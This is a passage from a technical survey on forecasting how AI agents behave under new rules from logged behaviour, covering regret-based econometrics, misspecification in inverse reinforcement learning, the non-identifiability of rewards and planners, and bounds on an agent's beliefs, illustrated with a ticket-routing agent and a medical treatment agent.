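The second application was school choice, with three students who rank three schools in the same order. Each student gets a utility of 5 from their first choice, 4 from their second and 0 from their third. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills as many first choices as possible, a student may gain by listing the second-best school first to be sure of a place there. Under random serial dictatorship, students choose in a random order and have no reason to misreport their preferences.

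For a switch from Boston to random serial dictatorship, the bounds on truthfulness are wide even with a small tolerance. In the optimistic case students stop misreporting, and in the pessimistic case nothing changes, because the logs don't show whether a student who listed the second-best school first was misreporting or really preferred it. For the opposite switch, the method correctly predicts that truthfulness will fall and total welfare will stay the same. The students reported truthfully under the old rules, so their preferences can be read from the logs, and because those preferences are identical, any allocation gives a total welfare of 9.

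The third application involved groups of 11 people choosing a point between 0 and 1, each wanting it to be close to their own ideal. If the group uses the median of the reports, nobody has a reason to lie. The same is true of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which uses the mean but charges people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. The two differ greatly in robustness. A false report usually leaves the median unchanged, so it doesn't hurt the person who makes it, and even a small tolerance allows people's real ideals to be far from their reports. Under VCG, any false report changes what the person pays, so the reports are better evidence of what people want.

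For the ticket agent, too, logs are stronger evidence about choices where a mistake would have cost the agent a lot.

### Inferring values from low regret

Peysakhovich and colleagues assume that agents are close to an equilibrium under both sets of rules. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) makes a weaker assumption for agents that are still learning. It assumes that an agent earns nearly as much over the whole logged period as it would have earned by repeating the best single action. The difference per round is the agent's average regret.

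They apply this to advertisers who bid for clicks on search results. Suppose an advertiser's logged bids brought 10 clicks an hour for \$10. A higher fixed bid would have brought 14 clicks for \$18, and a lower one 6 clicks for \$4. If the advertiser has no regret, the 4 extra clicks were worth no more than the extra \$8, so a click is worth at most \$2. The 4 clicks that the lower bid would have lost were worth at least the \$6 it would have saved, so a click is worth at least \$1.50. If the advertiser's regret may be as high as \$1 an hour, the range widens to \$1.25 to \$2.25.

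In general, let $v$ be the value of a click, $\Delta P$ the change in clicks from switching to some fixed bid, and $\Delta C$ the change in cost. Each possible bid then gives one restriction:

$$v\,\Delta P \le \Delta C+\epsilon.$$

Each restriction rules out everything on one side of a straight line on a graph of $v$ against $\epsilon$. The remaining pairs form a convex set, which Nekipelov and colleagues call the rationalizable set. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that the analyst usually doesn't know how low the agent's regret is, so the method treats it as a second unknown. A larger regret allows a wider range of values. An analyst who wants a single estimate can choose the value that implies the lowest regret, but this adds an assumption. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) also assumes low regret, but covers a setting with several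 parameters instead of a single bid.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing advertiser accounts that changed their bids often. They measured regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. For about 30% of an account's ads, the bids were consistent with some value and almost no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread roughly evenly up to 40%. Advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated value on average. The true values were unknown, so these data could not show whether the estimates were right.

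### An experiment with known values

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) tested the method in an experiment where they assigned the values themselves. The 120 participants competed in groups of five, with each group bidding for five advertising positions in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. The value of a click ranged from 21 to 45 coins. Half of the groups used the VCG payment rule, under which bidding one's true value is always best. The others used the generalised second-price rule common in online advertising, under which the best bid depends on what others do.

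Nisan and Noti estimated each person's value from the second half of the auctions and compared it with the assigned value:

| Payment rule | Lowest-regret estimate | Estimates that assume best responses or equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 23.37% error | 23.38% |
| Generalised second-price | 25.51% error | 28.94% and 30.60% |

The lowest-regret method did at least as well as the alternatives, although only its advantage over the 30.60% result was statistically significant. The players kept changing their bids and never settled into an equilibrium, so the weaker assumption did not reduce accuracy.

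The errors varied greatly with the value being estimated. Players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what they could have earned from the best fixed bid, while those with the lowest value lost more than half. Under VCG, the estimates were off by about 13% for players with the highest value and about 40% for those with the lowest. The low-value players kept overbidding in auctions they should have been losing, so the method overestimated how much they valued clicks. More data would not average out these mistakes, as it partly would if they were random.

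Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017), in *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, suggest two reasons why the result may be less worrying in practice. First, the experiment paid people to stay, whereas frustrated bidders in a real market can leave. Second, they argue that measuring regret as a percentage favours high estimates of bidders' values, and that absolute regret would have worked better for low-value bidders. The second reason does not seem to apply to the 2018 results, since the procedure Nisan and Noti describe already minimises absolute regret.

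A bidder's estimated value is not enough to forecast its behaviour, because many ways of learning lead to low regret. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) therefore also estimates how each bidder learns. In the paper's main model, a bidder moves its bid in the direction that would have increased its last payoff, and the step size is estimated from the data.

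Noti and Syrgkanis used two weeks of Bing data on thousands of bidders. Their method was about as accurate as machine-learning forecasts based on past bids when market conditions in the test period resembled those in training, and significantly more accurate when conditions had changed. It also did better than models in which bidders always respond optimally to the latest conditions. Its predictions improved when the model allowed for bidders who valued having their ads seen as well as clicked, which suggests that the standard payoff formula was slightly wrong.

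Noti and Syrgkanis provide the best evidence here that low regret is a useful reference model under new conditions. But they made point forecasts using one value and one learning rule per bidder, so they did not test whether bounds around such a forecast would contain the actual outcome.

### Who chooses the tolerance

Analysts can report a breakdown point and let readers choose the tolerance, but readers then have to judge whether the breakdown point is large. The ticket agent's breakdown point of 0.5 looks like a safe margin next to the logged gap of 1, but it looks small next to a result from the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% in that experiment, where a payoff model predicts no fall. Even if the original compliance was 99%, the payoff model's error in log odds was more than 5. Five other AI models showed no fall, so a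 tolerance that suits one model may be far too small or too large for another.

An analyst can also estimate the tolerance from the logs, as the smallest regret that can explain them. Jalaly and colleagues point out that this is only a lower bound on the agent's actual regret, because the analyst has chosen the value that makes the agent look as rational as possible.

The result also depends on the reference model. Suppose the analyst starts from exact optimisation rather than logit and allows some average regret. Under the old rules, the ticket agent lost one unit on each of the 27% of tickets it sent to review, so its average regret was 0.27. After the swap, if $w$ is ¼, the fast path is worth half a unit less than review. Using it for a share $f$ of tickets then causes an average regret of $0.5f$, so a tolerance of 0.27 allows a fast share of up to 54%. The analyst can conclude that the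 agent will use the fast path less than half the time only if the tolerance is below 0.25, but the logs require a tolerance of at least 0.27. The same conclusion held with a margin when the reference model was logit.

An operator who knows which learning algorithm the agent uses can take the tolerance from theory. For example, the exponential weights algorithm gradually favours actions that have earned more. Hartline shows that, with $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and $h$, a suitably tuned version has an expected average regret of at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ after $n$ rounds. For two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 1,000 rounds, this limit is about 0.05. With 1,000 logged tickets, the ticket agent's regret of 0.27 would be far above it. Operators have no comparable guarantee for an agent whose choices come directly from a language model.

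### Whether past regret limits future regret

Peysakhovich and colleagues apply the same tolerance to both sets of rules. However, the logs contain evidence only about the old rules, and regret may be higher just after a change. In Nisan and Noti's experiment, average regret was significantly higher in the first third of the session than in the last third, for every level of value. When estimating values, Nisan and Noti left out the first half of the auctions to give players time to learn. A tolerance based on experienced agents could therefore be too small for the same agents when the rules are new to them.

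Even a guarantee of low regret may not help, because it applies to the whole run. Suppose the ticket agent always takes the path with the higher total payoff so far, which is roughly how exponential weights behaves. It pursues the speed reward and has used the fast path for 1,000 tickets, earning 1,000 units. After the swap, review takes another 1,000 tickets to catch up, and the agent keeps using the fast path until then. Over all 2,000 tickets it has earned 1,000 units, the same as it would have earned by always using either path. Its regret is therefore zero, although it has made the wrong choice on every ticket since the swap. Hartline shows that another player can exploit this kind of delay by changing its behavior halfway through a game.

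### How small regret can hide a large change

Average regret measures the agent's loss, which can stay small even when its behavior, which the operator usually cares about, changes a lot. An agent loses almost nothing by switching between two actions that are worth almost the same to it. If $w$ is 0.45, the fast path is worth 0.1 units less than review after the swap, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows any fast-path share from 0 to 100%.

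Hartline gives an example with two players. When the first player moves "up", the second earns nothing by choosing "left" and a tiny amount, say 0.001, by choosing "right". The first player earns 1 if the second chooses left and 0 otherwise. A second player that optimises exactly will choose right, so the first earns 0. If the second player tolerates a regret of 0.001, it may always choose left, and the first then earns 1.

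An average can also hide large mistakes in rare cases. If 1% of tickets involve refunds, an agent with an average regret of 0.01 could make a one-unit mistake on every refund ticket and be perfect on everything else. An operator changing the refund rules would need a separate tolerance for refund tickets.

Peysakhovich and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only low-regret mistakes, whereas people's departures from rationality are often systematic and can have high regret. The lowest-value bidders in Nisan and Noti's experiment are an example. With $w$ at ¼, if the ticket agent lost half its best possible payoff after the swap, it could send 75% of tickets down the fast path. With no limit on its irrationality, it could send all of them.

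## The case that unknown irrationality defeats the prediction

Every method so far assumes something about how well the agent pursues its reward, such as exact logit choice or a limit on its regret. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can learn without any such assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind machines that learn human values by watching people, but their argument applies to any agent whose reward and rationality are both unknown.

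Armstrong and Mindermann split the agent into a reward function $R$, which describes the agent's goals, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Logit choice and exact optimisation are both possible planners. The observer sees only $\pi$ and has to infer both $R$ and $p$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot identify them, because every reward function fits every policy under some planner. Their one-line proof uses the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

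More data may not remove this ambiguity. If the analyst knows the agent's planner, watching the agent in a second environment can rule out rewards that fitted its behaviour in the first. Without that knowledge, the analyst can make any reward fit the new behaviour by supposing that the agent makes different mistakes in the second environment.

### Three explanations of one log

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy. Their policies involve no randomness, so suppose that some detail of each ticket, such as its number, settles which path the ticket agent picks, and that 73% of tickets go down the fast path. Now suppose the operator charges the agent two units for each use of that path:

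| Planner | Reward before the penalty | Fast share in the logs | Fast share after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: repeats the logged policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | 73% | 73% |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the path in the logs, 0 for the other | 73% | 0% |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the path in the logs, 0 for the other | 73% | 100% |

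The penalty makes the fast path the worse option on every ticket, so the greedy agent abandons it and the anti-greedy agent always uses it. The logs cannot rule out any of these pairs, though few people would seriously propose one as an account of the agent.

### Why simplicity does not exclude them

Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In any pair that fits the logs, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and a little more code turns the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. How much more depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that encodes the true pair as a single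 character, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable language can express the extra steps briefly.

An observer who relies on simplicity also cannot tell whether an agent is good at getting what it wants or equally good at getting the opposite. If $(p,R)$ fits the agent's behavior, then so does $(-p,-R)$, where the planner $-p$ treats any reward as if its sign were reversed. The two minus signs cancel and add almost nothing to the length of the program.

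Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the account a person would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a human planner would have to include such details. This part of the argument may not apply to a simple ticket-routing program, but the rest does.

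"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody can deduce these from observation alone. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. An operator who applies them to an AI agent needs a separate reason to think they fit.

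### From rewards to forecasts

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns rewards. The following extension to forecasts is not in their paper.

Suppose a rule change turns the agent's reward from $R$ into a different reward $R'$. Let $\pi$ be the logged policy and $\pi'$ any policy that is possible under the new rules. Now define a planner with

$$p(R)=\pi, \qquad p(R')=\pi',$$

and any outputs for other rewards. This planner fits the logs perfectly and predicts $\pi'$. Since $\pi'$ could be any policy, the fast path's share could be anything, and its sharp bounds are 0 and 1. If the change affects transitions or information instead, the planner can take the rules as a second input, and the same construction works.

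Recovering the agent's reward exactly would not narrow these bounds, because the construction works for any $R$. A preference for simplicity doesn't narrow them either, since "always fast" and "always review" take hardly any code to describe. The bounds do narrow when a rule change leaves the agent no choice, such as withdrawing the fast path, or when the change never reaches the agent's inputs.

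The analyst can narrow the interval only by restricting how the agent's irrationality can vary with the rules. Assuming logit choice both before and after the two teams swap speeds, with $w$ between 0 and 1, gave 27% to 73%. Assuming instead that the agent acts out of habit gives exactly 73%. The logs fit both assumptions, so the analyst has to defend the choice between them with other evidence.

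### Which modelling mistakes are harmless

A roughly correct behavioural model may still give a wrong answer when the rules change. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. They point out that a model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors in how the task leads to it might do worse. If the goal then disappeared, the model that fitted better would wrongly predict that the person carries on.

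*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies exactly which mistakes the standard models tolerate under two tests. The weaker test requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Mistakes that pass the weaker test | Mistakes that pass the stricter test |
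|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation | None | None |
| Logit choice | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Entropy-regularised choice | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

A mistake that passes these tests can still make a forecast wrong. Suppose the ticket agent's true $\beta$ is 2 but the analyst assumes 1. With logged log odds of 1, the fast path is worth half a unit more than review, but the analyst infers a whole unit. Both rewards rank the paths in the same order, but after a half-unit penalty on the fast path, the analyst predicts a fast share of 62% and the true share is 50%. Getting $\beta$ wrong is equivalent to getting the exchange rate between penalties and rewards wrong. It would not affect the forecast for the team swap, which involves no outside amount.

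With limited data, a wrong $\beta$ can also harm the inference. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in small grid environments with four values of $\beta$, ranging from random to near-optimal behaviour. Slightly underestimating the agent's rationality appeared to do less harm than overestimating it.

None of the standard models passes even the weaker test if the analyst gets the discount factor or the transition probabilities wrong. In 2023 Skalse and Abate thought a small error of this kind would probably leave the inferred reward close to the true one, but in their next paper they showed that it might not.

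Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how close two rewards are by first removing from each the parts that don't affect how it ranks policies, such as the term $c(s)-\gamma E[c(s')\mid s,a]$. They then scale the remainders to the same length and take half the straight-line distance between them. This distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

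They prove that the slightest error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which they call very large. For example, suppose the ticket agent's true discount factor is 0.90 and the analyst assumes 0.92. One reward that fits the logs under the assumed discount factor gives 100 for closing a ticket the same day and subtracts 91 for using the fast path, which makes the fast path worth $0.92 \times 100 - 91 = 1$. With the true discount factor, the fast path is worth $0.90 \times 100 - 91 = -1$, so an agent with this reward would prefer review.

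The example depends on two huge payoffs that almost cancel. If the analyst can assume that both payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the same error changes the gap between the paths by at most 0.02 and the 73% share by less than half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction.

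Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging when measured by the distance between rewards. In any behavioural model where the policy varies continuously with the reward, including logit, two almost identical policies can come from rewards with nearly opposite rankings. For example, an agent that uses the fast path for 50.1% of tickets slightly prefers it, while one that uses it for 49.9% slightly prefers review. The distance between their rewards is 1, the maximum, yet under logit both would use the fast path for about 27% of tickets after a one-unit penalty on it. A large error in the inferred reward therefore does not necessarily mean a large error in the forecast.

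### Biases with limited effects

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both negative and positive results about inferring rewards from a wrong model of people. The negative result is a theorem about continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a steering wheel. For any logged data, there is a possible person whose behaviour almost matches the model's in every situation, but whose true reward is very far from the one the analyst infers.

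In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst sees one choice. The person follows the logit model unless their reward parameter is below 0.001, in which case they are vastly more likely to pick numbers in a tiny interval around the logged one. The logged choice is then strong evidence for a parameter below 0.001, but an analyst who assumes plain logit misses it. The example only works if the bias is exactly where the data happen to fall, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover agents with only two actions, like the ticket agent.

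The good news requires two conditions. Unlimited ambiguity about the reward must not arise, so a single set of reward parameters $\theta^*$ has to fit best. The policies must also be strongly log-concave in those parameters, which roughly means that an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become more attractive again later. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ is then at most proportional to the error in the model:

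$$E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

Here $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true policy and the assumed one, and $c$ measures how strongly log-concave the policies are. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues also bound $D$ when the person has slightly wrong beliefs about transitions or a discount factor different from the one assumed. These bounds can be loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities allows a divergence of up to 4. By comparison, a model that predicts a 73% fast share for an agent that always chooses review has a divergence of only 1.3.

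This result is consistent with Skalse and Abate because it rules out by assumption the ambiguity behind their example with payoffs of 100 and −91. They object that a unique best-fitting reward rarely exists in practice and that log-concavity is hard to check. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

They also tested the relationship in simulations. In three grid environments, agents either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too little about later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, where a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, simulated pilots either misjudged their engines or had not finished learning. In all these cases, small errors in the assumed model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

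Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank as the analysts' model moved from near-optimal play towards the human policy. That position was the only unknown in the reward, so the test provides little evidence about agents with many unknown payoffs. It also measured error in the reward and did not test forecasts under new rules.

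A known bias can even help an analyst infer the reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with eight kinds of departure from rationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and random noise. In small random environments, seven of the eight could make behaviour more informative about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour, as long as the analyst used the correct model of the bias. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four rewards tested, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if their reward put enough weight on speed, and their behaviour gave about one of the two bits needed to identify the reward.

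When Chan and colleagues wrongly assumed logit choice for biased agents, the inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was often much better. An analyst may therefore need to know only the type of irrationality in the agent's planner, but must have evidence for it other than the fit to the logs.

### When a wrong reward still gives the right forecast

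An operator who wants a forecast may not care whether the reward behind it is correct, and some wrong rewards still give correct forecasts. Suppose the ticket agent follows logit choice, but the analyst infers the opposite reward and a planner that favours worse actions. The two sign errors still cancel if the operator swaps the teams or halves all payoffs, so the analyst's forecast is correct.

If the operator adds a one-unit penalty to the fast path, the two accounts imply different behavior. The logit agent's fast share falls to 50%. In the mirror-image account, the planner prefers the path with lower reward, so the penalty raises the share to 88%. The response to a penalty of known size, which was the easiest to predict when only the reward was unknown, can therefore show that the assumed planner is wrong.

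Other results allow correct forecasts without full knowledge of the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that observing an agent in environments with linearly independent transition matrices can guarantee transfer even if the reward is not fully identified. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) aims to predict the set of actions an AI might take without first recovering its reward. But to answer Armstrong and Mindermann, a method must also restrict the planner.

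### When limited irrationality leaves useful bounds

The more direct reply is that real agents are not arbitrarily irrational. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace the behavioural model with a declared cap on how far each observed agent falls short of the best possible return. Their method keeps the set of all reward functions under which every agent stays within its cap. Adding agents never enlarges this set, and is guaranteed to shrink it if the new agents try enough new actions and have a small enough cap. Kim and colleagues also prove that standard methods based on logit-style models or on rankings of the agents can retain a fixed error on data that reduce their own method's error to almost zero.

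A cap on regret that is too low may exclude the true reward. Even a correct cap leaves some degenerate explanations in place, including a reward that is the same for every action. Of the three pairs that fit the ticket agent's logs, a strict cap under the old rules excludes only the anti-greedy one. The other two, with indifferent and greedy planners, both have zero regret in the logs, but they predict fast shares of 73% and 0% respectively after the two-unit penalty.

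A cap that also holds under the new rules does more. Suppose the operator charges $k$ units for using the fast path, and the agent's average regret per ticket is at most $\epsilon$ both before and after. For the fast share to rise, some tickets that used to go to review must now take the fast path. If the fast path was worth $g$ more than review on such a ticket, the agent lost $g$ by choosing review before the change and loses $k-g$ by choosing the fast path after it. These losses add up to $k$. If $g$ is negative or greater than $k$, the total regret is even larger. The share of tickets that switch in this direction is therefore at most $2\epsilon/k$, and

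$$\text{fast share after the penalty} \le 0.73 + \frac{2\epsilon}{k}.$$

With a penalty of two units and a cap of 0.1, the fast share can be anything from 0 to 83%. The analyst doesn't need a logit formula to calculate this range, and the only thing they need to know about the reward is the size of the penalty. If the cap applied only to the old rules, the upper bound would go back to 100%, because the agent might have been indifferent between the paths and then started making large mistakes under the new rules.

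*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) has the same kind of restriction. It covers agents observed under several sets of transition probabilities, and gives guarantees about using the inferred reward in other environments, assuming that one reward applies in all of them. The guarantees still hold if the behavioural model is wrong, but with an added error proportional to the agent's suboptimality. They are useful for a moderately irrational agent, but if the agent is far from optimal, the error can be too large for the guarantees to be informative.

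The limit of $2\epsilon/k$ also shows that small penalties give weak bounds. In Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell by 66 percentage points once the prompt mentioned a fine. If the model expected to pay the full $2,400 every time, that fall would imply an average regret of at least $792 per purchase in one of the two conditions. If it expected a 10% chance of an audit, the expected fine would be $240, and a regret cap of about $79 per purchase would allow the same fall.

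## Whether the agent's beliefs about the new rules can be bounded

Even an operator who knew the ticket agent's reward exactly might be unable to predict how it would respond to new rules, because the agent acts on what it believes those rules will cause. Suppose it pursues the speed reward, which it gets only for closing a ticket the same day. The forecast that its use of the fast path falls to 27% after the two teams swap speeds holds only if the agent knows about the swap. If the agent thinks the swap has happened with probability $q$, it expects the fast path to close a ticket the same day with probability $1-q$ and review to do so with probability $q$. The log odds of the fast path are then $1-2q$, so its share is 27% if $q$ is 1, 50% if $q$ is ½, and still 73% if $q$ is 0. An operator who doesn't know the agent's beliefs can therefore only place the share between 27% and 73%, the same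 interval as when the reward is unknown.

Doubt about the agent's beliefs also weakens conclusions that seemed safe. One is that, under logit choice, the fast share will be below half after the swap if the agent's reward for using the fast path, $w$, is at most ¼. When $w$ is ¼, this is true only if $q$ is above ⅔.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind work out how tightly an agent's past behaviour bounds its beliefs about new rules. They assume that the reward is observed and that the agent's world model, its implicit beliefs about what its actions cause, is unknown.

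### From a world model to a decision

A structural causal model describes a system as a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from some of the others and from hidden factors. An intervention, written $do(z)$, fixes a variable $Z$ at the value $z$ and leaves the other variables' functions unchanged. For example, if the operator adds staff to keep the ticket queue short, the queue's length no longer depends on how many tickets arrive, but it still affects closing times in the same way.

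Bellot and colleagues use one such model for the real environment and another for the agent's world model. The second must reproduce the agent's choices, but it need not exist in the agent's code. The agent takes the decision with the highest expected reward $Y$ according to its world model, where $Y$ lies between 0 and 1.

An assumption called grounding connects the world model to the logs. An agent is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the results of every decision $d$ match what actually happens there:

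$$\widehat P_d(V)=P_d(V) \quad\text{for every } d.$$

Here $V$ is the set of all observed variables, $P_d$ gives their true probabilities when the agent takes decision $d$, and $\widehat P_d$ gives the corresponding probabilities in the agent's world model. Grounding is plausible for an agent that learned by trial and error in the logged environment, but it does not determine what the agent expects after an intervention.

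The preference gap is the difference between what the agent expects from two decisions after the intervention:

$$\Delta_{d>d^*}=\widehat E[Y\mid do(z),d]-\widehat E[Y\mid do(z),d^*].$$

If the gap is positive in every world model that fits the logs, the operator can rule out $d^*$. An agent is "weakly predictable" if the operator can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if only one decision remains.

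### Two world models for a medical agent

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, $Z$, is either 0 or 1 and affects the outcome. The agent is grounded, so it knows how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment. It will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes $Z$ at 1.

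The example has five equally common types of patient, which neither the agent nor the operator can tell apart. The table shows which treatments work for each type at its usual blood pressure, and which would work at $Z=1$ under two possible world models.

| Patient type | Usual $Z$ | Works at usual $Z$ | Works at $Z=1$, first model | Works at $Z=1$, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
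| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| *Success rate, treatment 0* | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| *Success rate, treatment 1* | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the logs exactly. They agree about patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, and differ only about patients nobody has observed at that blood pressure. Once the second drug fixes $Z$ at 1, an agent with the first model prefers treatment 1, by 0.8 to 0.2, while an agent with the second prefers treatment 0, by 0.8 to 0.4.

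The full range of the gap follows from the worst-case reasoning that Manski applied to missing outcomes. In the logs, 40% of patients have $Z=1$. With treatment 1, all of them do well, and with treatment 0, half of them do. The agent could believe anything about the other 60%. It may therefore expect treatment 1 to succeed at a rate between 0.4 and 1, and treatment 0 at a rate between 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest possible gaps are

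$$\min \Delta_{1>0}=0.4-0.8=-0.4, \qquad \min \Delta_{0>1}=0.2-1=-0.8.$$

The operator could rule out treatment 0 only if the first number were positive, and treatment 1 only if the second were. Both are negative, so the agent might choose either treatment. The second world model in the table is a worst case for treatment 1 because it gives a gap of exactly −0.4.

The logs do rule out some beliefs, since without them either gap could be as low as −1. This can help bound the behavior of an agent that does not always choose the option that looks best to it. If such an agent followed logit choice, with a success worth one unit, it would choose treatment 1 for between 40% and 69% of patients, though Bellot and colleagues do not combine their bounds with logit choice.

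### When the operator can rule out a decision

Suppose a share $p$ of past cases already had the value of $Z$ that the rule change will impose, and that the agent's decision does not affect $Z$. In those cases, decision $d$ succeeded at a rate $s$ and decision $d^*$ at a rate $s^*$. After the change, the agent must expect at least $sp$ from $d$ and at most $s^*p+(1-p)$ from $d^*$. The operator can therefore rule out $d^*$ if

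$$s-s^* > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

In the medical example, the success rates differ by 0.5, but if $p$ were 0.4, they would have to differ by more than 1.5, which is impossible. Success rates can never differ by enough if the new condition held in half of past cases or fewer.

The condition is easier to meet when a rule change extends an already common situation to every case. Suppose a ticket agent values only same-day closing, and the operator will add staff to keep the queue short. The queue was already short for 80% of past tickets. On those tickets, the fast path closed 90% the same day and review closed 50%. The agent must therefore expect a same-day closing rate of at least 0.72 from the fast path and at most 0.60 from review. The gap is at least 0.12, so an agent that always takes the better option will not use review.

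The agent may also see some information $c$ before it decides, such as the type of customer. The first theorem of Bellot and colleagues covers this case. Under $P_d$, let $b$ be the probability that a case has both $c$ and the new value of $Z$, $s$ the success rate in such cases, and $m$ the probability that $Z$ has a different value. Let $b^*$, $s^*$ and $m^*$ be the corresponding numbers for $d^*$. The operator can rule out $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

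$$\frac{sb}{b+m}-\frac{s^*b^*+m^*}{b^*+m^*}>0.$$

The first fraction is the least the agent could expect from $d$, and the second is the most it could expect from $d^*$. The denominators account for its beliefs about how common $c$ will be after the change. Without this information, they equal 1 and the condition reduces to the simpler one above. If the inequality fails, there are two world models that fit the logs but rank the two decisions in opposite orders.

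For a rule that has never applied, the first fraction is 0 and the second is 1, so the left-hand side is −1, its lowest possible value. Grounding then doesn't restrict what the agent expects, so the ticket agent's belief about the team swap could be anything from 0 to 1.

**Several environments.** Their second theorem covers an agent grounded in several environments, each of which already fixes some of the variables that the new rule will fix. Write $L_i(d)$ for the first fraction, calculated from environment $i$, and $U_j(d^*)$ for the second, calculated from environment $j$. The operator can then use the best combination:

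$$\Delta_{d>d^*}\ge\max_{i,j}\,[L_i(d)-U_j(d^*)].$$

For example, suppose the operator will keep the queue short and also restrict the agent to returning customers. Both conditions held for 40% of past tickets. If the closing rates on those tickets were again 90% and 50%, the gap could be as low as $0.36-0.80=-0.44$. But suppose the operator also has logs from a month when extra staff kept the queue short, and 80% of that month's tickets came from returning customers. With the same closing rates, the lower bound rises to 0.12, so the operator can rule out review. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding such an environment never loosens the bound. But the agent must have learned what its decisions cause in that environment too.

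**Unspecified changes.** The third theorem shows that if an agent knows which variables will change but not how, the operator can never rule out any decision. Suppose the medical agent is told only that something about patients' blood pressure will be different. It might believe that every patient's $Z$ will switch to the other value. The logs contain no outcomes for patients at their other value, so the agent might also believe that treatment 1 will always fail there and treatment 0 will always work, or the reverse. The gap can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the logs contain. Lucas's advice to announce a policy as a rule that people understand applies here too, because an operator who tells an agent only that "the routing rules are changing" has no basis for a forecast.

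Partial information about the change can help. Suppose the medical agent moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have $Z=1$, up from 40%, and it knows this figure. For a patient with $Z=1$, the lower bound for treatment 1 is

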